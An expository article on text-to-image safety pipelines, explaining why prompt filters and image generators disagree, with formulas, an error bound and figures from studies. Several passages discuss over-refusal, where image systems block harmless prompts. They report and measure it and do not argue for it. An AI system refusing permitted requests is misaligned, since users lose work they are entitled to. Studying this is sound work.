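# Why a safety filter and an image generator disagree about the same prompt

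## How a prompt reaches the filter and the image generator

A text-to-image system makes a picture from a written request, called the prompt. Many operators place a prompt filter in front of the image generator to block requests for pictures they prohibit, such as sexual or gory ones. The filter checks the prompt before any image exists and either blocks it or passes it to the generator, the model that produces the image. Developers train the filter and the generator for different tasks, and the two encode text differently, so the filter may pass a prompt that yields a harmful image or block one that would have yielded a harmless image.

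Following one ordinary prompt through a system helps show where such conflicts come from. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, runs "A watercolor painting of an otter" through Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022. The model is old, but its developers documented it fully, and newer generators mostly keep its order of steps but use larger parts.

### One prompt, step by step

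In a hosted service, the otter prompt goes first to the prompt filter, which detects no policy violation and passes it on. If the filter had blocked the prompt, the generator would not have run. Part of the appeal of filtering early is that a blocked prompt uses almost no computation. Stable Diffusion itself came without a prompt filter, so whoever builds a service on the model has to add one. The file list of *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, released by CompVis, the research group behind the model, has a tokenizer, a text encoder, a denoising network, an image autoencoder and a safety checker, which checks only finished images.

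Next, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The notebook's tokenizer also pads short prompts and cuts off long ones so that all prompts have the same length. Developers can choose how the tokenizer splits text to suit the task. According to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), LongCat-Image splits any text inside quotation marks into single characters because this speeds up learning to draw legible lettering.

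The text encoder then turns the tokens into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) or sequence of vectors that represents the text. Stable Diffusion uses a sequence with one vector per token. Each vector also carries information about the surrounding words, so "painting" gets a different vector in "a painting of an otter" than in "painting the fence".

Texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

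cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. The number has meaning only within one encoder, because one encoder can place two sentences close together while another places the same two far apart.

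From here on, the generator works only with the embedding. For example, sample code in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* model card loads the generator without a text encoder, sends the prompt to one on another server, and passes the generator only the vectors that come back.

The image generator works on a latent, a compressed array that stands in for the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computation. Most of the data in a digital image describes detail that people can hardly see, so the researchers first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images, and then ran the heavy computation on the compressed version. In Stable Diffusion, the autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and keeps 4 values at each position, according to CompVis' *Stable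 Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The otter picture is 512 by 512 pixels with 3 colour values each, or 786,432 numbers. Its latent is 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many.

The latent starts out as random noise. At each step the denoising network receives the current latent, the step's place in the schedule and the embedding of the prompt, and it estimates how much of the latent is noise. A scheduler removes part of that noise and the cycle repeats, 30 times for the otter. The embedding enters through an operation that Rombach and colleagues built into the network, cross-attention:

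Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q comes from the latent, K and V come from the embedding, and d is the number of entries in each row of Q and K. Each position in the latent has its own row of Q. The softmax turns how well that row matches each token into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the sum of the tokens' rows of V, multiplied by those weights. A region where the animal is forming can give "otter" a large weight, while "watercolor" can affect the whole image.

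The notebook strengthens the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. The network makes two noise estimates at every step, one with the prompt and one with an empty text, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε_empty + g (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

Here g is 7.5. At g = 1 the formula would return the plain estimate for the prompt.

Many recent generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity v that points from noise towards a clean latent. Each step moves the latent a little way along it: x_next = x + Δt · v. Some generators have also dropped separate cross-attention. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which a single network processes the prompt's vectors and the image's latent together as one sequence. The generator's autoencoder shrinks height and width 16-fold and keeps 64 values per position. Recent generators can also take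 fewer steps. The full version of Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40, and a distilled version takes 4.

After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. An image judge (a person or model) can then decide whether the finished image breaks the policy. In Stable Diffusion, the image judge is the safety checker included in the release, which flags sexual content. The otter image passes, and the user receives it.

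### The text encoders in use

The text encoder is the part of the generator that matters most for a comparison with the filter, and developers have changed it a great deal. Rombach and colleagues trained a text encoder together with the denoising network. Stable Diffusion's developers instead used the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions, and left its weights unchanged. CLIP's text encoder is small and works on short texts. Generators from 2025 and 2026 mostly use a large language model, or a vision-language model that accepts both text and images.

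The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for using Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to encode prompts instead of a language model from the same family. Its training had already brought language and images into a common space, it had lost little of its language ability, and it accepts images as input, which the team wanted for image editing. The generator uses the output of Qwen2.5-VL's last layer as its embedding of the prompt.

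*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba study of safety checks inside the generator, lists the encoders of five more open models. The large FLUX.2 model uses a vision-language model from the French company Mistral as its encoder, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

| Generator | Text encoder | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CompVis |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | *Qwen-Image Technical Report* |
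| LongCat-Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | *LongCat-Image Technical Report* |
| FLUX.2 | Mistral-3 24B | The Decoder |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen3-VL | *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3-4B | *InGuard* |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | *InGuard* |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ByT5 | *InGuard* |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | Qwen3-8B | *InGuard* |
| InternVL-U | InternVL3.5 | *InGuard* |

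Two models in the FLUX.2 family use encoders from different companies, so the product name alone is not enough to determine how a generator represents a prompt.

### Four kinds of prompt filter

The oldest kind of filter is a blocklist. It compares the raw text of the prompt with a list of forbidden words and returns a match or no match. It needs no training, and an operator can change it in seconds. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) reported in *Latent Guard* that Midjourney and Leonardo.ai, two commercial image services, appeared to rely on such lists at the time. Because a blocklist checks only spelling, it misses forbidden ideas expressed in other words and blocks harmless sentences that contain a forbidden word.

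A small text classifier takes the whole sentence as input. It has its own tokenizer and compact encoder, and it returns a score for each category in the policy, often a number between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, and the filter blocks every prompt that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones. Some classifiers return grades instead. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, the classifier graded sexual content and gore from 0 to 5, and the filter blocked sexual content from grade 3 and gore from grade 2. They tested two widely used encoders, mE5 with 282 million parameters and mBERT with 182 million. These filters are kept small because they must run in real time, and Wang and colleagues argue that their small size also limits their accuracy.

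An operator can also use a large language model as a moderator. The model receives the prompt, instructions that set out the policy, and possibly uploaded images. It returns a verdict, sometimes with a category or a reason. Unlike a word list, it can weigh context and apparent intent. It also costs far more to run, and Liu and colleagues doubted that operators could sustain the expense. Two years on, at least one large developer runs its checks this way.

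The remaining kind is a classifier that takes in the vectors the generator's own text encoder has produced for the image and returns a score or a grade. Liu and colleagues built an early example. A small trained layer on top of the text encoder maps the prompt and each forbidden concept to vectors, and the filter blocks the prompt if its cosine similarity to any concept exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues average the token vectors into one and pass that to a classifier with 6 to 16 million parameters, which is small because the text encoder has already done most of the processing. These filters are tied to one encoder, so a new generator generally needs a newly trained filter.

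### What deployed systems are known to run

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a commercial system. It describes two checks on a prompt before an image is generated. The first uses large language models to evaluate the request before it goes to the image generation model, and OpenAI refuses the request at that stage if this check finds a violation. Once the request reaches the image generation system, a separate "safety reasoning model" that handles text and images examines everything the user has supplied. The same model examines the finished image before the user sees it. In the card for the previous version, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the first check consisted of "safety classifiers". The newer card does not explain the difference, so the component may be new or only described differently.

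Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes FLUX.2, filters text prompts, uploaded images and output images in its paid service. It uses its own filters and others from Hive and Microsoft. Developers who use the service can adjust some of these filters, such as the one for gore. The company also publishes filters with the open version of the model, and the licence requires users to run filters or review images by hand.

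Neither developer publishes the details needed for a comparison. OpenAI does not disclose which language model screens prompts, the threshold at which it refuses them, or which text encoder the generator uses. Black Forest Labs names the suppliers of its filters but does not describe how those filters represent a prompt. Liu and colleagues complained in 2024 that information about commercial safeguards was limited, and what is known about the inner workings of these systems still comes mainly from open models.

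The otter prompt's path may also not describe OpenAI's products well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) states that image generation is built directly into the general-purpose model GPT-4o, unlike the earlier DALL·E 3 series. Such a generator need not have a separate text encoder, since the model that holds the conversation may encode the prompt itself. The 2026 card does not disclose whether the current models work the same way.

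OpenAI's first check runs before the image generation model receives the request, so it can't use anything the generator computes. Wang and colleagues describe the same separation as the conventional design across the field, with a text classifier before the generator, an image classifier after it, and neither having access to the generator's internal representations. Filters that use the generator's own embeddings are the exception.

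## What counts as a disagreement between filter and generator

Most filters run before the generator does, so whether a filter's decision was right depends on what the generator would have produced. The same prompt produces different pictures from different starting noise. A usable definition of disagreement therefore has to cover the whole range of pictures a prompt can produce.

### Prompt risk and tolerance

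The filter can be written as a function F, where F(p) is either "pass" or "block" for any prompt p. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), a paper on preventing unsafe images, uses this form for filters that compare embeddings. Such a filter compares text only with other text, never with an image, so the comparison cannot show whether a decision was correct.

Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, their method for rewriting risky prompts, treat the generator as a probability distribution over images. Write G(· | p) for the distribution of images that generator G makes from prompt p, and let an image judge give every image x an unsafety score U(x) between 0 and 1. The prompt risk is the average score:

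u(p) = E[U(x)], with x drawn from G(· | p)

If the judge answers only 0 or 1, u(p) is the chance that an image breaks the policy. With graded scores, a risk of 0.05 might mean that one image in twenty scores 1 and the rest score 0, or that every image scores 0.05. In Lee and colleagues' system, a safeguard model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the score U is the relative probability of "unsafe", so it also reflects how sure the judge is.

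The choice of judge can change u(p) substantially. Lee and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5, now an old model, to generate pictures from 1,000 prompts with unsafe wording, and their safeguard model gave the pictures an average score of 0.82. A pair of older detectors flagged about half of the pictures that the same generator made from prompts in the same collection.

The tolerance, τ, is the highest prompt risk that the operator accepts. Lee and colleagues call a prompt τ-safe if u(p) ≤ τ, and their default value is 0.05. Together with the filter's decision, this gives four cases:

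| | u(p) ≤ τ | u(p) > τ |
|---|---|---|
| Filter passes p | correct | miss |
| Filter blocks p | false alarm | correct |

A disagreement is a miss or a false alarm. It is defined for a specific filter, generator and policy, because the generator determines the images and the policy determines their scores.

The tolerance is separate from the filter's own threshold, which applies to a score that the filter computes from text. A text score of 0.3 does not necessarily mean that 30% of the images would be unsafe. The threshold determines which prompts the filter blocks, and the tolerance only determines which of those decisions count as errors.

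The definition can produce results that may sound odd when a prompt's risk is close to τ. Suppose that τ is 0.05 and the judge scores each image 0 or 1. Blocking a prompt with a risk of 0.04 counts as a false alarm, although one image in 25 would have been unsafe. Passing a prompt with a risk of 0.06 counts as a miss, although 94% of the images would have been harmless. Any cut-off produces such cases, but testers who worry about them can report how far u(p) is from τ as well as the number of errors.

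*Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* (2024) gives an earlier formal comparison of prompts and pictures. It applies one harm function H to both the prompt t and the image i, and defines harm amplification as H(i) > H(t), meaning the image is more harmful than the prompt. Amplification is a real fault, but it is not the same as a disagreement between filter and generator. If the filter passes an openly gory prompt and the generator draws an equally gory picture, the filter has missed even though nothing was amplified. If a harmless prompt leads to a slightly suggestive picture that the operator accepts, there is amplification but no miss. Comparing H(t) with H(i) also requires a scale on which a sentence and a picture can be equally harmful, while identifying misses and false alarms requires scores only for pictures.

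### Why one image does not settle a case

Take a prompt with a 5% chance of an unsafe image each time the generator runs. A user who asks for four images gets at least one unsafe image with probability

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

or 18.5%, assuming that the runs are independent. By the fourteenth image, an unsafe one is more likely than not to have turned up.

A single harmless picture is weak evidence that the filter was right to pass a prompt. A prompt with a risk of 0.05 gives a harmless picture 95% of the time, but a prompt with a risk of 0.5, far above any sensible tolerance, still gives one half of the time. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than 0.05, a tester would need 59 harmless pictures in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A single unsafe picture doesn't prove that the filter was wrong either, because a prompt with a risk of 0.01, well within a tolerance of 0.05, still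 produces an unsafe picture once in every hundred runs on average.

The operator should also decide whether the tolerance applies to an image or to a request. If every request returns four images and the operator wants at most a 5% chance that any of them is unsafe, the tolerance per image has to be about 1.3%.

### What to keep apart from a disagreement

The definition assumes that the filter and the image judge apply the same policy, but often they don't. A developer may have trained the filter on an outdated or misread version of the rules, for example one that prohibits nude statues when the operator allows them. The filter then blocks a request for a photograph of a nude Greek marble statue because it applies the wrong rule, even though it predicts the picture well enough.

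*InGuard*, by Wang and colleagues, uses one scale for prompts and another for images. A prompt describing a stabbing without blood gets gore grade 2 of 5, which counts as risky, while a picture of the same stabbing with no visible blood gets grade 1 of 2, which counts as safe. A prompt for a picture of someone in lingerie also counts as risky, but a strongly suggestive picture without explicit exposure counts as safe. In such cases, a filter that grades the prompt perfectly will still conflict with a generator that draws it faithfully. In a raw count, these conflicts look like false alarms. A tester can identify them by applying the filter's written criteria to the finished picture. If the picture breaks those criteria but not the ones used to judge images, the two sets of rules differ, and predicting the picture more accurately would not resolve the conflict.

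People may also dispute what the policy ought to be. In *OVERT*, a collection of harmless prompts that image systems tend to refuse, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that values and cultural norms differ too much for a universal definition of a harmful prompt. They count a picture of someone forging a signature on a cheque as harmful because it depicts a real crime, but they would accept similar acts in a clearly fictional setting such as a video game. An operator could reasonably accept both. Wang and colleagues' image judge counts any amount of visible blood as gore, so under their policy a picture of a child's grazed knee could be unsafe. Someone who finds that absurd disagrees with the policy, even though the filter and the judge may agree completely about what the picture shows.

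The tolerance is open to the same kind of dispute. *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* sets no threshold for its measure and leaves it to be chosen for each product, with input from the people it affects. Once an operator has settled U and τ, the operator can count misses and false alarms. If either one later changes, the old counts no longer apply.

Finally, image generators often leave out part of what a prompt describes. Drawing a blue bicycle when the user asked for a red one has no bearing on safety, so an omission matters here only when the missing part is the forbidden part. The omission then lowers u(p), and a filter that blocks the prompt raises a false alarm for that generator. Lee and colleagues think that such omissions are common, and that they explain why detectors flagged only about half of the pictures from prompts with unsafe wording. The 0.82 average from their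 safeguard model suggests that lenient detectors also account for some of the unflagged pictures.

It is correct to count this case as a false alarm, but the next version of the generator might follow the prompt, and the same block would then be right. Testers can mark these cases by recording whether each picture matches its prompt. Leaving out part of a prompt can also raise the risk. If the prompt contains a negation, for example, the generator may draw what the user asked it to leave out.

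### Hard cases

Cheng and colleagues describe a candidate prompt that asks for a cartoon character "annihilating their fear of public speaking", with the fear drawn as a monster. A good reader knows what the phrase means, but whether the filter is wrong depends on what the generator draws. If it draws a cheerful cartoon, u(p) is low and a filter that blocks the prompt has raised a false alarm. If another generator renders the verb literally and fills the picture with gore, u(p) is high and a filter that passes the prompt has missed an unsafe one.

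Cheng and colleagues thought this prompt was too mild to cause many refusals. But DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1 [pro] refused another of their prompts, about using fireworks to destroy buildings in the game Minecraft, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it. These systems date from before 2025, and newer versions may behave differently. An outside observer also can't tell whether a prompt filter, an image check or the model itself caused a refusal, so a refusal alone is not yet a false alarm in the sense used here.

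Suppose a fraudster asks for a portrait of a friendly middle-aged man, planning to put it on a fake dating profile but not mentioning this in the prompt. The picture breaks no rule about what pictures may show, so if the filter passes the prompt, there is no disagreement. The picture will still do harm, but the harm comes from how the fraudster uses it, which neither the prompt nor the image reveals.

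The reverse problem occurs when a user chooses innocent wording to get a forbidden picture. Cheng and colleagues leave such prompts out of their collection because they regard them as human misuse rather than a failure of the model, which is sensible in a study of excessive refusals. Under the definition used here, however, a prompt is a miss if u(p) exceeds the tolerance and the filter passes the prompt, regardless of why the user chose the words.

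**Prompts that are offensive only as text.** Suppose a prompt for a mountain landscape contains a racial slur. The generator may ignore the word and draw mountains, so the prompt risk is close to zero and blocking the prompt counts as a false alarm. It may also paint the word on a signpost. Whether that picture is unsafe depends on whether the policy covers lettering. Wang and colleagues instructed their judge that text in an image could not trigger a violation, so even the signpost scores 0 under their U. Early generators rarely drew legible words, so the question hardly came up. Now that developers train generators to draw lettering, as the LongCat-Image team did, a policy for images should cover it. An operator may have good reasons to ban slurs in prompts anyway, for instance because other users can read them, but u(p) is irrelevant to that rule because the rule concerns the text rather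 than the image.

The prompt p must also include everything the generator receives. A request to alter an uploaded photograph has no definite risk without the photograph.

### The right decision depends on the generator

The filter's decision depends only on the prompt, but u(p) also depends on the generator. When one filter serves two generators, the same decision can therefore be right for one and wrong for the other.

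This puts a floor under its error rate. Fix the policy and the tolerance. Let d be the share of prompts on which generators A and B differ in outcome, so that one of them calls for a block and the other for a pass. Let e_A and e_B be the filter's error rates with each generator, counting misses and false alarms alike. Then:

1. On every prompt where A and B differ, the filter's single decision is wrong for exactly one of them.
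2. Hence e_A + e_B ≥ d, and the average error (e_A + e_B)/2 is at least d/2.

The average equals d/2 only if the filter makes no mistakes on the prompts where the generators agree. A larger or better-trained filter cannot get below that figure. Randomising doesn't help either, because a filter that blocks a disputed prompt with probability q is wrong with probability 1 − q for one generator and q for the other, which still adds up to 1. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the filter can block every disputed prompt, but it will still be wrong for one of the generators. Telling the filter which generator will receive the prompt does help, as does training a separate filter for each.

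For an indication of how large d is in practice, Wang and colleagues sent the same sexual prompts to five recent open generators and recorded the hit ratio, the share of images that the image judge flagged. I2P consists of prompts that real users wrote. Six-CD keeps only prompts that gave an unsafe image in at least four of five attempts when its makers tested them.

| Generator | I2P, sexual prompts | Six-CD, sexual prompts |
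|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 16.49% | 46.28% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 12.77% | 55.32% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 4.26% | 26.06% |
| InternVL-U | 4.26% | 17.02% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 3.21% | 11.17% |

On I2P, Z-Image-Turbo produced flagged images for 16.49% of prompts, about five times FLUX.2-klein's 3.21%. The researchers made one image per prompt with a fixed random seed, so these figures do not give u(p) for any prompt. They do bound d if "outcome" means the verdict on that one image. The two generators must differ on at least 16.49 − 3.21 = 13.28% of the prompts, and on at most 19.70% if no prompt produced a flagged image from both. A filter that served both would then be wrong at least 6.6% of the time on average. For HunyuanImage-2.1 and FLUX.2-klein on Six-CD, the same calculation gives at least 22%.

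Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus model did the judging. Wang and colleagues checked about 1,000 of its labels by hand and found more than 98% of them correct. Errors of one or two per cent could distort a figure as low as 3.21%, but they could hardly produce a gap of 13 points. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the percentages fit a sample of about 188 prompts (31 out of 188 is 16.49%), which would give the gap a standard error of about 3 points.

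The Six-CD column also shows that risk measured on one generator poorly predicts risk on another. Six-CD chose its prompts because they reliably produced unsafe images. On the newer generators, between 11% and 55% of those prompts produced unsafe images.

Two of the five generators, Qwen-Image-2512 and HunyuanImage-2.1, share most of their text encoder, but HunyuanImage-2.1's hit ratio was three times as high on I2P and twice as high on Six-CD. The text encoder therefore can't be the whole explanation, and what a generator has learned to draw probably matters too. Wang and colleagues list filtering of the training images, the architecture and the judge's ability to recognise content as possible causes of the differences between generators, which their test could not separate.

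Their own set of 10,000 prompts also shows the effect on an actual filter. The filter, built on the small encoder mE5, reads only text, so it made the same decisions whichever generator came next. It flagged 35.38% of the prompts that gave safe images on HunyuanImage-2.1 and 47.06% of those that did so on FLUX.2-klein. The published rates imply that it flagged about 6,770 prompts in both cases, of which about 1,570 would have given a safe image on HunyuanImage-2.1 and about 2,670 on FLUX.2-klein. Including the prompts it let through that gave unsafe images, the filter's error is about 19% with the first generator and 29% with the second, or 24% on average.

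Much of that 24% comes from sources other than the difference between the generators, including the mismatch between the prompt and image scales. The two generators' shares of unsafe images differ by 12.5 points, so the bound guarantees only 6.2% for any shared filter. But the scales were the same for every generator, so their mismatch alone would not explain why false alarms rose by more than a thousand.

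The dependence may be weaker between closely related models. Lee and colleagues ran all of I2P, including its non-sexual prompts, on three older Stable Diffusion models without added safeguards. Their detectors flagged 36% of the images from version 1.5, 35% from version 2.1 and 31% from SDXL. Similar averages can come from different sets of prompts, so d could still be substantial, but an operator who moves between versions of one model may face less risk than one who changes supplier.

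### Intent and outcome

One could object that a filter ought to stop people who want harmful pictures, whatever the generator draws. Someone who asks for a gory picture and gets a harmless one by luck has still asked for it and may get it on the next attempt. The user's intent also stays the same when the operator replaces the generator, so a filter for intent could work with every model, and the d/2 bound would not apply. Only a filter for intent could catch the fraudster who wants a friendly portrait.

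A single picture is a poor basis for judging a filter because luck affects which picture the generator produces. The risk u(p) avoids this problem by averaging over the possible pictures. A prompt that produces gore in half of all runs has a risk of 0.5, even if the first picture is harmless.

A harder problem for the objection is that the filter receives the user's text but not their intent. A medical illustrator and a person who enjoys gore can type the same sentence. The filter must give both the same decision, so it will be wrong about one of them. The d/2 bound rests on the same argument, with two generators in place of two users. The fraudster's prompt is an extreme case, because nearly everyone who asks for a friendly portrait has an innocent use for it.

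Judging prompts by intent also misses images that nobody wanted. If a generator turns an ordinary request for a portrait into a sexual image, a filter for intent would be right to pass the prompt, because the user meant no harm. But an operator whose policy prohibits such images needs to count the result as a failure.

Researchers in this field mostly define risk by outcome. Wang and colleagues grade a prompt by the image they expect it to produce, and Cheng and colleagues call a prompt harmful if it is likely to result in inappropriate image content. Cheng and colleagues also include intent in their description of harmless prompts, which are "intended to be policy-compliant" and expected to give safe images. These two conditions usually hold together, but a user with good intentions can still get an unsafe image from an unreliable generator.

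The objection does hold for requests that an operator forbids outright. Few operators would accept a request for sexual images of children just because their generator cannot draw them. The request itself breaks the rule, so the correct decision is the same for every generator. An operator with rules about both requests and images needs to count disagreements separately for each. Otherwise, a block that is correct under the ban on requests could be counted as a false alarm under the policy on images.

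## How their training objectives differ

A filter can apply the right policy and still disagree with the generator, because developers train the two for different jobs. They choose a loss, which measures how wrong a network's outputs are on the training examples, and adjust the network's weights to lower it. The network tends to keep the input features that help lower the loss and can discard the rest.

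### The losses side by side

A classifier used as a prompt filter gives each prompt p a score q(p), its estimate of the probability that the prompt is unsafe. Developers usually train it with cross-entropy:

L_filter = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log q(pᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − q(pᵢ))]

N is the number of training prompts, pᵢ is the i-th prompt, and yᵢ is its label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. An unsafe prompt that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Filters that grade several kinds of content add up several such losses. The classifier in *InGuard* has one shared set of layers and three outputs, for sexual content, gore and protected intellectual property.

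CLIP's text encoder learned alongside an image encoder, from batches of N captioned images:

L_CLIP = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)) + log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ))]

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for image i and caption j, multiplied by a learned scale factor. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image i, out of all N captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption i.

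Newer generators mostly take their text encoder from a language model, which learned by next-token prediction:

L_LM = −(1/M) Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

M is the number of tokens in the training text, wₜ is the token at position t, and P is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it.

The generator's own loss compares a prediction with a training image. In flow matching, the training program takes the latent z of an image, an array ε of random noise and a random time t between 0 and 1, and mixes them as x_t = (1 − t)ε + tz. The loss is then

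L_gen = E ‖v(x_t, t, c) − (z − ε)‖²

where c is the embedding of the image's caption, v(x_t, t, c) is the velocity that the network predicts, and z − ε is the true direction from the noise to the image. The double bars and the 2 stand for the sum of the squared errors over all entries, and E is the average over images, noise and times. Older diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion mix the noise in by a different formula and predict the noise itself, so their loss is E ‖ε̂(x_t, t, c) − ε‖², with ε̂ for the network's estimate.

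For the text "a brown dog asleep on the left of a sofa", the four losses differ in which details they reward a model for keeping.

| Component | What helps lower the loss | What makes little or no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Anything that separates prompts labelled unsafe from prompts labelled safe | The dog's colour and pose, and the sofa |
| CLIP text encoder | Anything that distinguishes this picture from the others in the batch, such as "dog" and "sofa" | "Left", unless the batch has a similar picture with the dog on the right |
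| Language model | Anything that helps predict the next word, including tone and topic | Visual details that people rarely write about |
| Generator | Anything that helps predict the picture, including colour, pose and position | Politeness, or the user's reason for asking |

The generator's loss has no term for safety, so a captioned photograph of a wound trains the network in the same way as one of an otter. CLIP's loss has no such term either, and Liu and colleagues found that its vectors for safe and unsafe prompts are mixed together.

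The generator's loss also gives little weight to small objects. In Stable Diffusion's 64-by-64 latent, a 32-by-32-pixel object takes up 16 of the 4,096 positions, or 0.4%. A small weapon or wound can determine whether a picture breaks the policy, but drawing it wrongly barely changes the loss.

### From different losses to different decisions

The argument that these losses lead to disagreements has three premises:

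1. The filter needs only the features of a prompt that help predict its labels.
2. The generator needs every feature that helps predict the picture.
3. Some features change the risk of the picture but did not vary with the labels in the filter's training data.

The filter can therefore give the same score to two prompts, one with a risk above the tolerance and one with a risk below it. It makes the same decision on both, so it is wrong about one.

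The third premise has to be about risk, not just appearance. A filter can ignore the colour of a sofa without becoming less accurate, because no policy depends on that colour.

The first premise is only that the filter may discard a feature, not that it will. A filter built on a pretrained encoder probably keeps many features that its labels never required. But the filter's last layer also has to give those features sensible weights. If a feature never varied in the training data, the loss contained no information about its weight, so the filter's response to that feature in a new prompt is close to arbitrary. The premises therefore show that disagreements can happen, but how many occur depends on the filter and has to be measured.

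*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with old components. A 2022 classifier for "not safe for work" text screened prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which made two images for each prompt that passed. The filter cut the share of prompts that led to at least one risky image from 97.6% to 1.3% for explicit pornography, but only from 67.6% to 26.1% for bloody content and from 73.7% to 62.7% for trademarked logos. The logo result is mostly a mismatch of policies, because nobody had trained the filter to detect logos. Blood is a fairer test, since "not safe for work" usually covers it.

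### The objection from large language models

This argument seems not to apply to a large language model used as a moderator. Next-token prediction has taught it far more than the difference between two labels, and the operator can give it the policy in words. An operator could even use the same model to moderate prompts and to encode them for the image generator. Z-Image-Turbo's text encoder is Qwen3-4B, which can also answer questions about whether a prompt breaks a rule. Such a moderator should recognise that a cartoon character "annihilating" a fear is a figure of speech, regardless of how annotators have labelled the verb.

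This objection refutes the first premise as stated, but a narrower argument still holds. A moderator's training usually contains no information about what a particular generator draws. The moderator can work out what a prompt means and perhaps what a typical picture of it would look like. But how risky a prompt is also depends on the generator's training images, and the moderator, like any shared filter, gives a prompt the same verdict for every generator unless the operator tells it how the generators differ.

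How much this matters depends on how much a prompt's risk can vary between generators that share a text encoder. A controlled experiment from 2026 measured this variation.

### One generator, seven training sets

In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter flow-matching generator on seven sets of captioned images. They started from 7.94 million synthetic images, of which LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that classifies images as safe or unsafe, flagged 96,000 (1.2%). To vary the training set, they removed the flagged images, duplicated them, or drew smaller subsets. They kept the architecture, the number of training steps and the text encoder (T5-Gemma) the same.

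Each finished model made 10,000 images, one for each prompt in a test set of 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 meant to produce unsafe images. LlavaGuard then classified the images.

| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| About 7.9 million | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 26.4% |
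| 1.00 million | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1.00 million | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 0.10 million | 1.2% | 23.5% |

Three other image judges gave different absolute rates, from 9.2% to 19.3% for the model trained on cleaned data, but with all three, the rate rose as the share of unsafe training data increased.

The 1.2% set of 7.94 million images and the 9.6% set of 1 million contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, yet the model trained on the second set produced far more unsafe pictures. This is probably because L_gen is an average over training images, so the influence of the unsafe ones depends on their share of the total. Friedrich and colleagues also trained a model on data with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long, so it processed each unsafe image twice as many times. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

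Almost all of the effect came from prompts meant to elicit unsafe pictures. On those, the rate was 18.3% after training on cleaned data and 29.2% after training on the most contaminated set. On safe prompts, it stayed between 0.5% and 1.5% for all seven models, which the researchers regard as the judge's noise level.

These figures quantify the argument against the language-model moderator. The models with the lowest and highest rates differ by 9.8 percentage points on the same prompts, so their images must have received different verdicts on at least 9.8% of the prompts. By the d/2 bound, any filter that reads only the prompt and serves both models, whether it is a blocklist or a large language model, would be wrong about those images at least 4.9% of the time on average. The test set is made up mostly of risky prompts, so the figure would be lower for ordinary traffic.

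### The risk that remains after cleaning the data

The model trained with no flagged images still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of the prompts. LlavaGuard may have overlooked some unsafe training images, so Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that all four judges considered safe, which removed another 14.7% of the cleaned set. After they retrained the model, the rate fell to 13.6%. Overlooked images thus seem to account for only about three of the 16.6 percentage points, which is plausible given that 1.2% contamination had added four points. They also tried about 1.5 million real web photographs that LlavaGuard had passed, and the rate rose to 23.1%.

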